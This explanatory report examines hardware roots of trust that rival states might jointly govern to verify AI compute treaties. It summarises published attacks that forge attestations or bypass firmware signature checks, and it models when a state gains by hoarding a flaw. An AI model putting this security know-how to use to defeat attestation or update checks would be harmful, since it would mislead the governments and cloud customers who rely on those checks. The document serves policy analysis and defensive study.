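# Withheld Flaws and Blocked Updates in Hardware Roots of Trust Governed by Rival States

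## What it means for rival states to share a root of trust

A root of trust is the hardware and initial code in a computer that must work correctly for all later security checks to be reliable. It may be a small block of circuitry on the main chip or a separate chip, and it runs a short program before the rest of the machine starts. Most recent phones, laptops and servers contain one. Usually, a single company designed it and holds the keys needed to authorise changes to its code.

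Several states would have to approve the design of a jointly governed root of trust and any change to the code it runs, even if those states are rivals. No such device appears to be in service. Researchers have proposed it mainly as a way for governments to check one another's compliance with agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). But each government could gain by finding a flaw in the device and keeping quiet about it, or by refusing to approve a repair.

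### One boot, from power-on to attestation

The program that loads an operating system can check it for tampering, but something else has to check the loader, and something else has to check that. In *Roots of Trust are difficult*, the security blogger mjg59 (2023) traces this chain of checks down through the firmware, the low-level code that a chip runs, to the processor itself. He defines the root of trust as whatever has to be sound for the rest of the computer to be sound. The factory fixes some firmware in the silicon, and a signed update can replace the rest.

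The specification of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, describes one such boot in detail. Caliptra's small processor is among the first parts of the chip to start when the power comes on. It runs code from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can alter after manufacture. The rest of the chip passes it a firmware image, and the ROM code checks the image's signature, which the maker computed from the image and a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the image since.

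An attacker could sign a bad image with his own key, so the ROM code must check that an image's public keys are trusted. The factory burns a hash of the trusted keys into fuses, which are bits of memory that can be written once and never cleared. A hash is a short number computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a quite different number. The ROM code hashes the public keys included in the image and rejects the image if the result doesn't match the hash in the fuses.

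Before any new layer of firmware starts, the layer below records it by taking a hash, which engineers call a measurement, and adding this to a register that later code can extend but never overwrite. If the register holds R and the new measurement is m, the new value is H(R, m), the hash of the two together. Each value therefore depends on everything that ran before it, in order, and later firmware cannot erase the evidence of what ran before it.

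The last step is attestation, in which a device makes a signed statement of which firmware it is running. Each chip holds a unique secret number. During the boot, it combines this secret with the measurements to derive signing keys, so altered firmware gets a different key and cannot sign as the original. A remote party can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns with the measurements and a chain of certificates leading back to the maker. The random number proves that the answer is not a recording.

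Before any replaceable code runs, the chip must also measure its own checking policy and the keys it accepts, a requirement that mjg59 pointed out and designers sometimes miss. Otherwise someone could swap in a processor that accepts different keys, and the attestations would look the same. In 2023 he found that Intel's version of the mechanism seemed to take these measurements, but he could find no public evidence that AMD's did.

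Attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is trustworthy. *Securing the Boot Process*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that with the security chips in ordinary computers, the person reading the attestation still has to judge whether to trust the software it names. The Caliptra specification gives the example of a chip that can change firmware versions without restarting, and whose version 2 turns out to have a security flaw. A remote party can replay the chip's log against its register to establish that the chip has not run version 2 since its last cold boot. This helps only a party who already knows that version 2 is flawed. If only one government knows, machines that have run version 2 will still pass the other governments' inspections.

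### Signing keys, old versions and code that nobody can change

Whoever holds the signing key decides what the machine may run. With Intel's Boot Guard, for example, the manufacturer burns its key into the hardware, and according to *Securing the Boot Process*, the board will not start if its owner installs firmware of their own choosing. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra splits this power between the vendor and the owner, typically a cloud company. A chip with the owner's key in its fuses will run only firmware that both have signed. Requiring signatures from two parties is therefore already ordinary engineering, though requiring them from hostile governments would be new.

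Firmware signatures do not expire by themselves, so an attacker could reinstall an image that the maker signed in January even after somebody found a flaw in it in March. Rollback protection prevents this by making a device refuse to return to older firmware once newer firmware is installed. CHIPS Alliance assigns some of Caliptra's fuses to a security version number, and the ROM code compares each new image against it. The number can only go up because nobody can clear a fuse.

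Signed updates cannot change the ROM, however many key-holders approve them. A flaw there lasts as long as the chip does, unless firmware that loads later can work around it. The same is true of cryptography built into the circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), citing an industry consortium, notes that when such a method becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. If a flaw is in replaceable firmware, however, the key-holders can fix it if they agree to.

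### Why rivals would want one in common

The main published case concerns AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from the familiar arms control problem that states pass up agreements they would otherwise want because they cannot tell whether the other side is complying. AI makes this problem worse because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the chips inside are computing. An inspector with full access could find out, but would also learn the host's commercial and military secrets.

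Attestation is one way around this. A chip could sign a narrow claim, such as that it was not used to train a model with more than an agreed number of operations, and reveal nothing else. But the claim is only as reliable as the chip's root of trust, as Harack and colleagues state explicitly.

Leading AI chips already have a root of trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the one in Nvidia's H100, which has keys fused into the chip at manufacture, boots only signed firmware, and produces attestation reports. That may be enough for Nvidia's customers, but the Chinese government has less reason to rely on signatures that depend on an American company's keys, and the US government would presumably feel the same about a Chinese chip. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. *International Security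 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites both as reasons why states would fear subtle backdoors in someone else's design.

A suspicious buyer also cannot verify an advanced chip with a microscope. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image one without destroying it. They know of no way to prove that two chips are identical either, so a buyer who takes one apart learns little for certain about the others. They conclude that states could verify advanced chips only by building them together, and they expect firms and governments to resist because joint production would expose the leading manufacturers' trade secrets.

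### What joint governance would involve

The fullest statement of the idea is a set of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder, and published in April 2025. In the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that a neutral inspector would be ideal, but that no candidate exists whom all the major powers would trust. They propose a device to do the inspector's job. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor, and everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through that processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys.

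The guarantee processor could be limited to verification, signing claims about what the AI chip had done and leaving governments to decide how to respond. Or it could enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of any model above a certain size. Those rules could be controlled by anyone from the chip's owner to what Petrie and colleagues call a "quorum of states". Control by a quorum would make the root of trust jointly governed.

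Aarne and Petrie see several routes to a shared design. States could review an existing design line by line, with its designers justifying each choice, or draw up a new one together. If they trusted each other too little for that, two blocs could each build a processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down whenever their outputs differed. This would defeat a backdoor that one bloc had planted in its own processor, but it would do much less against an error in the common specification, because both processors would reproduce it. All these approaches depend on openness, and the published drawings that let every government check the device would also let every government's intelligence service search it for weaknesses.

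Manufacturing would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting cameras and resident observers in the factories, having someone other than the manufacturer test the devices, and allocating finished devices to customers at random so that nobody could arrange to receive a doctored batch. Inspectors would also remove perhaps one device in a thousand for exhaustive tests and imaging. If a saboteur slips n altered devices into production and inspectors sample a fraction p, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 63% for 1,000 altered devices but 0.1% for a single one. Harack and colleagues warn that in some attacks one compromised chip inside a trusted cluster would be enough. Imaging compares a chip with its blueprint, so it would miss a mistake in the blueprint itself, which would be present on every chip.

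The proposal depends on firmware updates because both AI and the rules for it will change, and because early firmware will have bugs. The companion engineering report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), adapts the usual signature check to require approval from k of n parties. In the simplest configuration it describes, the factory loads the public keys of the major states or blocs into each guarantee processor, and an update takes effect only if all of those states or blocs have signed it. Firmware would also expire, so that owners could not simply ignore a new version. The devices would have rollback protection for a reason specific to treaties: without it, a state could attest that it had installed the new rules and then secretly go back to the old ones.

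All of this remains a proposal. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, and they estimated that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to produce a working version of the whole system. The closest existing example is probably Caliptra, whose ROM and firmware CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes as "consortium governed", but the consortium consists of companies that want to sell compatible products.

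Interest in chip-based checks has continued since. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists on-chip mechanisms among its means of verification, including some that would let an international council switch chips off. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the technical options but leaves aside legal and sovereignty questions, which may well be harder for a jointly governed device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes avoiding a shared chip by tapping a data centre's network traffic, so that nobody has to trust the processors inside it.

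### Blocs A, B and C

Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, have agreed to limit how much computing any of them may put into training a single AI model. Their data centres all use chips with the same root of trust, running the same firmware, version 7. Each bloc holds one private signing key, and every chip contains the three matching public keys. Under the strictest rule, a firmware update needs all three signatures, though a looser rule might accept two.

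Engineers in A find a flaw in version 7. A can use it to train a model beyond the limit while its chips still accurately attest that they are running version 7. A may also be able to exploit the flaw in B's and C's chips to read their data or shut them down. Security specialists call this a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. B and C cannot write a patch until they know about the flaw, and A would lose both advantages by telling them.

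Now suppose that B finds the flaw instead, announces it, and writes version 8 to close it. C reviews the new code and signs. A does not. Under the strict rule every chip in all three blocs stays on version 7, with a hole that everyone now knows about. A may have an honest reason, such as a suspicion that B has hidden a backdoor in version 8. It may equally have been using the hole for a year. From outside, the two look alike: a signature that does not arrive. (Had the flaw been in the ROM, A's signature could at best have approved a workaround.)

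Aarne and Petrie consider a state that finds a way to break a very large number of devices at once, then withholds its signature from any change to the rules, and so becomes the only party the rules no longer bind. They think this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to many key states, which is one reason they lean towards agreements in which the chips only verify. Under such an agreement, a state that catches another cheating can drop its own restraint immediately, without waiting for anybody's signature. But it still has to catch the cheating, and a flaw known only to the cheating state may be what keeps that state's attestations looking clean.

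## How flaws in existing roots of trust are found and repaired

Most public evidence about flaws in roots of trust comes from confidential computing, a service that lets a cloud customer run software on a server without trusting the company that operates it. The processor encrypts the customer's memory so that the operator cannot read it, and the processor's root of trust signs an attestation report, which the customer checks before sending any data. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's are SGX and TDX. The arrangement resembles a treaty in that the root of trust is supposed to guard against the party that controls the machine.

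The location of a secret flaw largely determines what a government could do with it and whether anyone could repair it. The flaw may be in code fixed at manufacture, in firmware that an update can replace, in the check that updates are genuine, or in the chip's protection against someone with physical access.

### Code fixed at manufacture

The best-known example is a flaw in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. In September 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX published an exploit for it called checkm8, which let someone with the phone in hand and a USB cable load software that Apple had not approved. The effect lasted only until the next restart. Apple's later chips do not have the flaw, but no update could remove it from the phones already sold.

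AMD's Milan server processors, a more recent case, show how far a maker can contain a ROM flaw that it cannot remove. In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in how Milan's security processor, the small separate core that serves as the root of trust, decrypts its firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that the faulty code is in the ROM and that Milan has no rollback protection for the first firmware the ROM loads, so an operator can always reinstall a vulnerable version. AMD responded by making sure that a machine running the old version could not be mistaken for an updated one.

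AMD used the attestation keys to contain the flaw. The factory burns a secret seed, s₂₅₅, into each chip's fuses. At every boot the ROM code hashes the seed repeatedly, so that sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ), and gives firmware with security version number v only a value computed from s_v. The attestation key is derived from that value. Nobody can reverse the hash, so firmware at version 3 can compute the keys for versions 2 and 1 but not for version 4. An attacker who takes over version 3 can sign as version 3 or older, but a customer who requires version 4 will reject those signatures. AMD raised the version number in 2021, which contained the flaw as long as the seed stayed secret.

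Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, recovered the seed with two attacks, neither of which needs physical access. AMD's 2021 bulletin had described the flaw without technical details, so they reverse-engineered the firmware and built an attack, MilanLaunchy, that let them run their own code on the security processor. The hardware stopped this code from reading the fuses that hold the seed but let it write to them, and their second attack, BadFuse, used this write access to recover the seed. With the seed, an operator can forge an attestation for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released.

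AMD did not treat this as an emergency. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first attack as an old one that the company mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on newer firmware. That is true, but a hostile operator can reinstall the older firmware. Shen and Qin reproduce a reply about BadFuse in which AMD's internal expert saw no need for action because an attacker would have to use MilanLaunchy first. That requirement does little to limit the attack, since the operator of a Milan chip can always use MilanLaunchy. Most of the remedies Shen and Qin propose, such as write protection for the fuses, are design changes for future chips. A customer who wanted to be safe from the attack would probably have to stop accepting Milan chips.

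If the chips in blocs A, B and C had a flaw like this one, the three governments would have to replace the hardware or stop relying on its attestations.

### Firmware that an update can replace

In August 2025 three researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about a flaw that was worse in some ways but much easier to repair. Before AMD's security processor turns on protection for customers' memory, it is supposed to check that the rest of the machine has set up its memory connections correctly and locked the settings. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing check on one of those locks. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) shows that an operator could use the flaw to read and change a customer's protected memory and to forge attestation reports, again with software alone.

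The missing check belonged in replaceable firmware, so AMD could add it. The company released fixes for its main server lines between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published its bulletin on 14 April 2026. Computer makers had four months or more before the bulletin to prepare their own updates.

Before finding the flaw, Schlüter and colleagues considered both Intel's and AMD's products, but they gave up on Intel's because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published documentation and some open-source code, and a comment in that code helped them work out how the settings were locked. The published drawings of a jointly governed device would help intelligence services find flaws in the same way.

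*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes another software attack on SEV-SNP besides Fabricked. The attack uses a part of the main processor that earlier attacks had largely ignored. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes one in which a malicious operator makes the security processor use out-of-date copies of data. A few small academic teams found these flaws in one company's products, and a well-funded intelligence service would presumably find more.

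### The check on signatures

A flaw in the signature check is particularly dangerous because repairs depend on that check. In a jointly governed device, the check stops the chip from installing firmware until several governments have signed it. A government that knew how to exploit the flaw could install any firmware without the others' approval.

Google researchers found a flaw of this kind in AMD's processors (CVE-2024-56161, nicknamed EntrySign). It concerns microcode, the lowest layer of instructions in the main processor, which determines how the processor carries out ordinary commands. AMD can change microcode after manufacture by issuing signed patches. Solar Designer (2025) quotes Google's explanation of the flaw in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a message to a public security mailing list. To check a patch, the processor used a function that resists forgery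 only while its key is secret, and every chip had to contain that key. Anyone who extracted the key from one chip could forge patches for all the chips that shared it.

According to AMD, someone with administrator rights on a server could load malicious microcode and compromise the secrecy and integrity of a customer's protected virtual machine. AMD's update fixes the flaw by replacing the weak function with a secure hash. AMD also updated the security processor's firmware so that the new check is in place before the main processor can install a tampered patch.

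Google notified AMD of the flaw on 25 September 2024. On 17 December, 83 days later, AMD gave its customers a fix under embargo, to be kept secret until the public announcement. (AMD's bulletin dates the first releases slightly earlier, to 13 December.) On 21 January 2025 Tavis Ormandy, one of the finders, wrote on the mailing list that a computer maker had apparently leaked the patch. ASUS had listed it on a public download page, and the mention disappeared within a day or so. Ormandy complained that he had not been allowed to see the patch before the leak.

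AMD and Google announced the flaw together on 3 February, 131 days after the report. Google said this was 46 days after the fix, but by its own dates it was 48. Google made a one-off exception to its usual disclosure policy to wait that long. It also withheld the technical details until 5 March so that users could re-establish trust in their machines. The list of affected products was still incomplete then. On 7 April, AMD added its newest generation, Zen 5, and aimed to release the server fix that month.

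### Physical protection

In 2025 researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on confidential computing. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the WireTap approach to DDR5, the type in current servers.

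The encryption in these processors always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise particular values without breaking the encryption. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues did this with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully updated and had fully trusted status. With such a key they could sign a report for a machine that had no protection.

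They then attacked Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects work on AI chips. They passed the check by presenting a genuine attestation from a different computer as their own, while running the work unprotected. Bloc A would want something close to this, a data centre whose attestations pass the check while its chips do something else.

Intel and AMD declined to treat the attack as a flaw in their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar answer to an attack that makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, a technique Battering RAM also uses. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode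 update could change the memory encryption on its existing processors.

The companies' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud service, where the customer relies on the operator to keep strangers out of the building. It does not suit a treaty, because the government that owns the building is the one under suspicion. Chuang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in some blockchain networks, which admit any machine that can produce a trusted attestation, wherever it is. After the disclosure, several of these networks began verifying that machines were in secure data centres, or working on admitting only listed processors. Governments could do the same, but they would then depend on whoever vouched for the location. Petrie and colleagues propose sealed enclosures for AI chips in an attempt to bring physical attacks back within scope.

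Firmware updates can protect against some physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD considered this attack out of scope too, but patched its processors anyway. It released the first fix on 10 November 2025 and announced the problem nine months later, on 11 August 2026.

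### Days from report to fix

The delays for cases with a known report date were as follows. Where a source gives only the month of the report, the delay is a range of days.

| Flaw | Where it is | Reported | First fix | Days to first fix | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode signatures | Signature check | 25 Sep 2024 | 17 Dec 2024 | 83 | 3 Feb 2025 |
| Fabricked | Updatable firmware | Aug 2025 | 26 Nov 2025 | 87–117 | 14 Apr 2026 |
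| MilanLaunchy | Boot ROM | 6 Jan 2026 | None for the ROM; 2021 firmware limits the damage | – | 12 May 2026 |
| BadFuse | Fuse hardware | 8 Apr 2026 | None; AMD saw no need for action | – | May 2026 |
| TEE.fail, on Intel processors | Physical protection | Apr 2025 | None | – | 28 Oct 2025 |

Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* gives the April date for TEE.fail and reports that the researchers told Nvidia in June and AMD in August.

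Five cases are too few for a reliable average, but AMD took roughly three to four months to fix each of the two flaws that an update could repair. AMD wrote and signed those fixes alone and had strong commercial reasons to finish them. Several governments reviewing one another's code would need more time, even if all of them wanted the patch.

The table also stops when AMD released a fix to computer makers, and the fix can take much longer to reach the machines themselves. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), published by the makers of this widely used version of Linux 18 months after Google's report, explains that owners need both an operating system update and new start-up firmware (the BIOS) from the computer's manufacturer. Without the new firmware, the processor cannot verify patches in the new signature format, so an updated system falls back on the last compatible microcode, from October 2025.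 Ubuntu had the necessary changes in its newest release and was still working on them for older ones.

### TCB recovery

Installing new firmware does not by itself restore trust in a machine's attestations. An attacker may have copied the machine's old attestation key before the flaw was fixed, and the people checking the attestations need to know which versions are now acceptable. Intel calls its procedure for handling both problems "TCB recovery". The TCB, or trusted computing base, is the hardware and firmware on which the attestation depends.

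Intel begins a recovery by publishing a new TCB level, which specifies the versions of microcode and other replaceable parts that a machine must have. Intel supplies the signed components, computer makers build them into their updates, and owners install the updates and restart their machines.

The new firmware has a higher security version number, and the attestation key changes with it. On AMD's chips, the hash chain described above produces the new key. The maker has to certify that key, so the machine also needs a new certificate, which AMD's customers can download from a company server. A thief with the old key can still sign as the old version but not as the new one, unless he has the underlying seed, as Shen and Qin did.

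In the last step, whoever checks the attestation, called the verifier, decides whether to trust the machine. Intel publishes signed reference data for this purpose. According to Intel, a verifier can compare the attestation with this data to tell whether the machine is current, out of date, or current but badly configured.

Intel does not make the old versions unacceptable at once. It warns that doing so might cause a service to suddenly shut out a large share of its users, whose machines had not yet received the update. By default, verifiers get the "standard" reference data, which stays at the previous level for 12 months after a recovery. Stricter verifiers can request the "early" data.

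If a second flaw turns up during the first flaw's one-year grace period, a machine that lacks both fixes can still pass the standard check. Suppose Intel announces one recovery in January and another in June. According to Intel's guidance, the early data in July will require the June level, while the standard data will still describe the level from before January. A verifier who wants the January level has to request it by number.

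Once Intel stops servicing a product, it no longer looks for flaws or issues updates. From the next recovery on, machines of that type get no positive result from Intel's data, even if their owners have maintained them carefully.

### A patch that verifiers ignore

An honest owner benefits from the patch as soon as they install it, but a dishonest owner can keep running the old version, which the attestation will accurately report. The patch constrains the dishonest owner only when verifiers start to reject that version.

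According to AMD's bulletins, a customer who wants to exclude the microcode flaw on Milan processors has to require a firmware value of at least 24, and excluding Fabricked as well raises the minimum to 29. A customer who set the minimum at 24 in early 2025 and never raised it will still accept machines that are vulnerable to Fabricked. Checking the version number is not always enough. When AMD patched the physical-access flaw it announced in August 2026, it left the bootloader's version number on Milan unchanged, so verifiers have to look for a separate marker in the attestation.

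Only the verifier can make these changes. Intel notes that any party can verify one of its attestations and that this party defines the checks. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that automatically produced fake attestations with a genuine key. Intel added the affected certificates to its revocation lists, but noted that verifiers had to download the new lists for this to have any effect. The sample checking tool that came with the bot contained an old list and would continue to accept the fakes.

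Reference data can also be too strict, as Intel's early reference data was in 2025. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a notice posted by Scott_R_Intel on the company's forum, explains that affected machines needed a BIOS update to get the best result, when a microcode update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. This is a nuisance for a cloud customer, but under a treaty it could make a compliant government look as if it were cheating.

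This gives a reluctant government a second chance to stall. Suppose B has found the flaw in version 7 and A, under pressure, signs version 8. The three blocs still have to decide when version 7 stops counting as compliant. If that decision also needs everyone's consent, A can ask for another year because its data centres need time to update. Intel gives the same reason for its grace period, and it may be true. Until the deadline, A can keep version 7 on any machines it likes, and their attestations will still be accepted. Letting each bloc set its own deadline would remove A's veto over the date, but B could then declare A's machines non-compliant the day after the patch came out, before A could realistically install it.

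## When a state gains by keeping a flaw secret

All the repairs described so far began with a report. The academics and Google engineers who found the flaws in AMD's and Intel's chips wanted to publish their work, so they lost little by telling the manufacturers. An intelligence service can use a flaw only while it stays open, so reporting it means giving it up. But the service's own country probably uses the same chips, and somebody else may find the same flaw. Hoarding, or keeping a known flaw secret in order to use it, is therefore a bet that nobody else will find it soon.

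### A model of the decision

Suppose bloc A has found a flaw in a chip that A and B both use. Using it secretly is worth V a year to A, perhaps in stolen information. If B has found the same flaw, A loses D a year to B's use of it. A doesn't know whether B has found it, but puts the probability at p(t) after t years. A's expected loss from leaving the flaw open is p(t) × D a year, so A does better to keep the secret as long as V is larger than that, which means as long as p(t) is below V/D.

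The probability starts at p₀, the chance that B already had the flaw when A found it, and rises because B keeps looking. If B finds it at a constant rate λ, then

p(t) = 1 − (1 − p₀)e^(−λt).

Setting this equal to V/D and solving for t gives the time at which A should report the flaw:

t* = (1/λ) ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − V/D)].

The formula holds when p₀ is below V/D and V is below D. If p₀ is already above V/D, A should report at once. If V is at least as large as D, A never reports, even if it is certain that B has the flaw too, because V/D is then at least 1 and no probability can exceed 1.

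If V/D = 0.3 and p₀ = 0.05, A should report once it thinks there is a 30% chance that B has the flaw. If B has a 5.7% chance of finding it each year, λ is 0.0587 and A waits about 5.2 years. If B's chance is 50% a year, λ is 0.693 and A waits about five months. The values of V/D and p₀ are illustrative, and no government publishes its own. The 5.7% comes from real data on a slightly different question.

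The model assumes that A cannot quietly repair its own chips while leaving B's vulnerable, and that the flaw is worth the same amount every year. Both assumptions may fail for a chip that enforces a treaty.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, examined more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a group of researchers that the report calls BUSBY. More than half of the flaws they used were still unknown to the public. The median share of the group's stock that outsiders found and disclosed was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%.

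Exploits in this collection had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart checked whether features such as the type of flaw or the system it affected predicted which flaws would last, and found nothing statistically significant. If that is right, a government can't easily pick out the flaws that are safe to keep.

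*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records of 2,679 flaws in four widely used pieces of software and found that a second party had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. An earlier version of the paper had put the overall rate at 15–20%, but the estimate fell after the researchers removed duplicates that did not come from two separate finders, including some that Google's automatic testing system had generated.

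Herr and colleagues think even the revised figures are probably too low. Few people report a flaw once a patch is available, and software projects don't always record a second report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher. At Android's rate rather than RAND's, A would keep its flaw secret for about 15 months instead of 5.2 years.

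The model requires the chance that one secretive organisation holds a flaw that another also holds, and neither study quite measures this. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the flaw as undiscovered. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises a similar objection and adds that the data set is small and may not be typical.

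The overlap between two intelligence services could well be higher than 5.7%. Ablon and Bogart suggest that their rate was low partly because people who develop exploits in private look for different flaws, with different techniques, from people who look for flaws to publish. Two intelligence services would presumably have more in common. The one small piece of direct evidence comes from a set of US National Security Agency (NSA) tools leaked in 2017. The set contained five serious flaws, and Herr and colleagues note that another party had already found one of them. They warn against reading much into this 20%, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its collection leaked.

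### Faster discovery with AI

Both studies used data from before AI became widely useful for finding flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) examined disclosure and exploitation statistics and found that AI was measurably changing how quickly people found and exploited flaws, and which types they found.

Faster discovery means a higher λ, which gives A a reason to report sooner. It could also raise p₀, because A and B may find the same flaws at about the same time if they run similar AI models over the same code. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, an older HackerOne account of work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, also favours faster discovery. It describes a model of the zero-day market and concludes that encouraging better discovery tools is a more efficient way for defenders to drain attackers' stockpiles.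 AI is such a tool, although attackers have it too.

AI's effect on hoarding is less clear than the formula suggests, because AI also makes a lost flaw easier to replace. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI might affect attack and defence, and predicts that it will improve some aspects, hinder others and leave some unchanged. A government that can find a new flaw every few months has no need to keep one for five years. It could report each flaw as the risk grew and still always have another available.

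Ablon and Bogart also argue that if there is nearly always another flaw to find, reporting one gives users only modest protection. This argument is probably weaker for a root of trust, which has much less code than an operating system. Repeated AI searches might eventually remove most of its flaws, but only if the people who find them report them.

### "Nobody but us"

Some flaws may be so hard to exploit that a government can ignore the risk of rediscovery. The NSA calls a flaw that it believes only the United States can use "nobody but us", or NOBUS. In 2013, Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that took several acres of supercomputers to exploit. He argued that the agency had no legal or ethical duty to try to get such a weakness patched. For such a flaw, p₀ and λ in the model are close to zero, and the time to report never comes.

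A few flaws in a shared root of trust might be exploitable by only one state. If A's engineers had built in a backdoor that opened only with a secret number known to them, B could discover the backdoor and still be unable to use it, although B could make it public. An ordinary programming mistake gives A no such advantage. A also can't count on an attack staying expensive, since TEE.fail demonstrated one using second-hand equipment.

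Critics of the NOBUS idea also point out that the NSA bought some of its exploits. Anyone with enough money could have bought them, and the agency had no way to make sure that a seller didn't sell the same exploit twice.

A rival can also steal knowledge of a flaw that it could never have found itself. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools taken from the NSA in 2013. The agency had known about the loss. According to press reports, it used its sensors to watch for anyone else using the tools, saw none, and did not feel obliged to warn the manufacturers straight away. On 14 April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years.

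Microsoft had released a patch in March, presumably because the NSA had finally told the company about the flaw. Many computer owners had not installed it, and others ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. In May the WannaCry malware, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread to businesses and hospitals around the world.

Not everyone blames the NSA for keeping the Windows flaw secret. Errata Security's *The NSA 0day debate* (2017) notes that nobody else seems to have found it in at least five years, and argues that people would probably have moved to Windows 10 before anyone did. It adds that announcing a flaw can itself lead to an attack. The Conficker worm of 2008, for example, was written after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. So even if the NSA had reported the Windows flaw in the normal way, criminals might well have used it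 for something like WannaCry.

The point about rediscovery is fair, and the case fits the low rediscovery rates that RAND found. The argument about patches is less convincing as a defence of the NSA. Owners had about two months to install the patch before WannaCry, and an earlier report would have given them years. Errata Security concedes that the leak gave WannaCry a head start.

The model can also account for theft. Suppose A's flaw is NOBUS, so B does not have it and will never find it independently, but each year there is a 5% chance that somebody steals it and B obtains it. With V/D still at 0.3, A should report the flaw after about seven years. It should report sooner if a leak would also give the flaw to criminals, as happened with EternalBlue, because D would then be larger.

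### What changes when rivals share the chip

Windows was in some sense already shared, since the NSA and its targets both used it. A jointly governed root of trust is shared much more fully, and most of the differences give A more reason to report a flaw.

D goes up because A depends on the same firmware in every AI data centre it owns. If B finds the flaw, all of them may be at risk at once. B could also use the flaw to break the agreement without A noticing, a danger A would not face with a flaw in an ordinary operating system.

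The chance that B already has the flaw goes up too. Each government's engineers would have studied the design before approving it, and any of them could have noticed the mistake and kept it to themselves. Both sides would go on studying the code for as long as the chips were in use. The effect on the example is large:

| Situation | V/D | p₀ | When A should report, if B's chance is 5.7% a year | When A should report, if B's chance is 50% a year |
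|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.3 | 0.05 | 5.2 years | 5 months |
| Damage doubles | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.9 years | 2 months |
| B is likelier to have the flaw already | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 years | 2 months |
| Both of these changes | 0.15 | 0.2 | At once | At once |
| Secret use is three times as valuable | 0.9 | 0.05 | 38 years | 3.2 years |
| Secret use is worth at least as much as the damage | 1 or more | Any | Never | Never |

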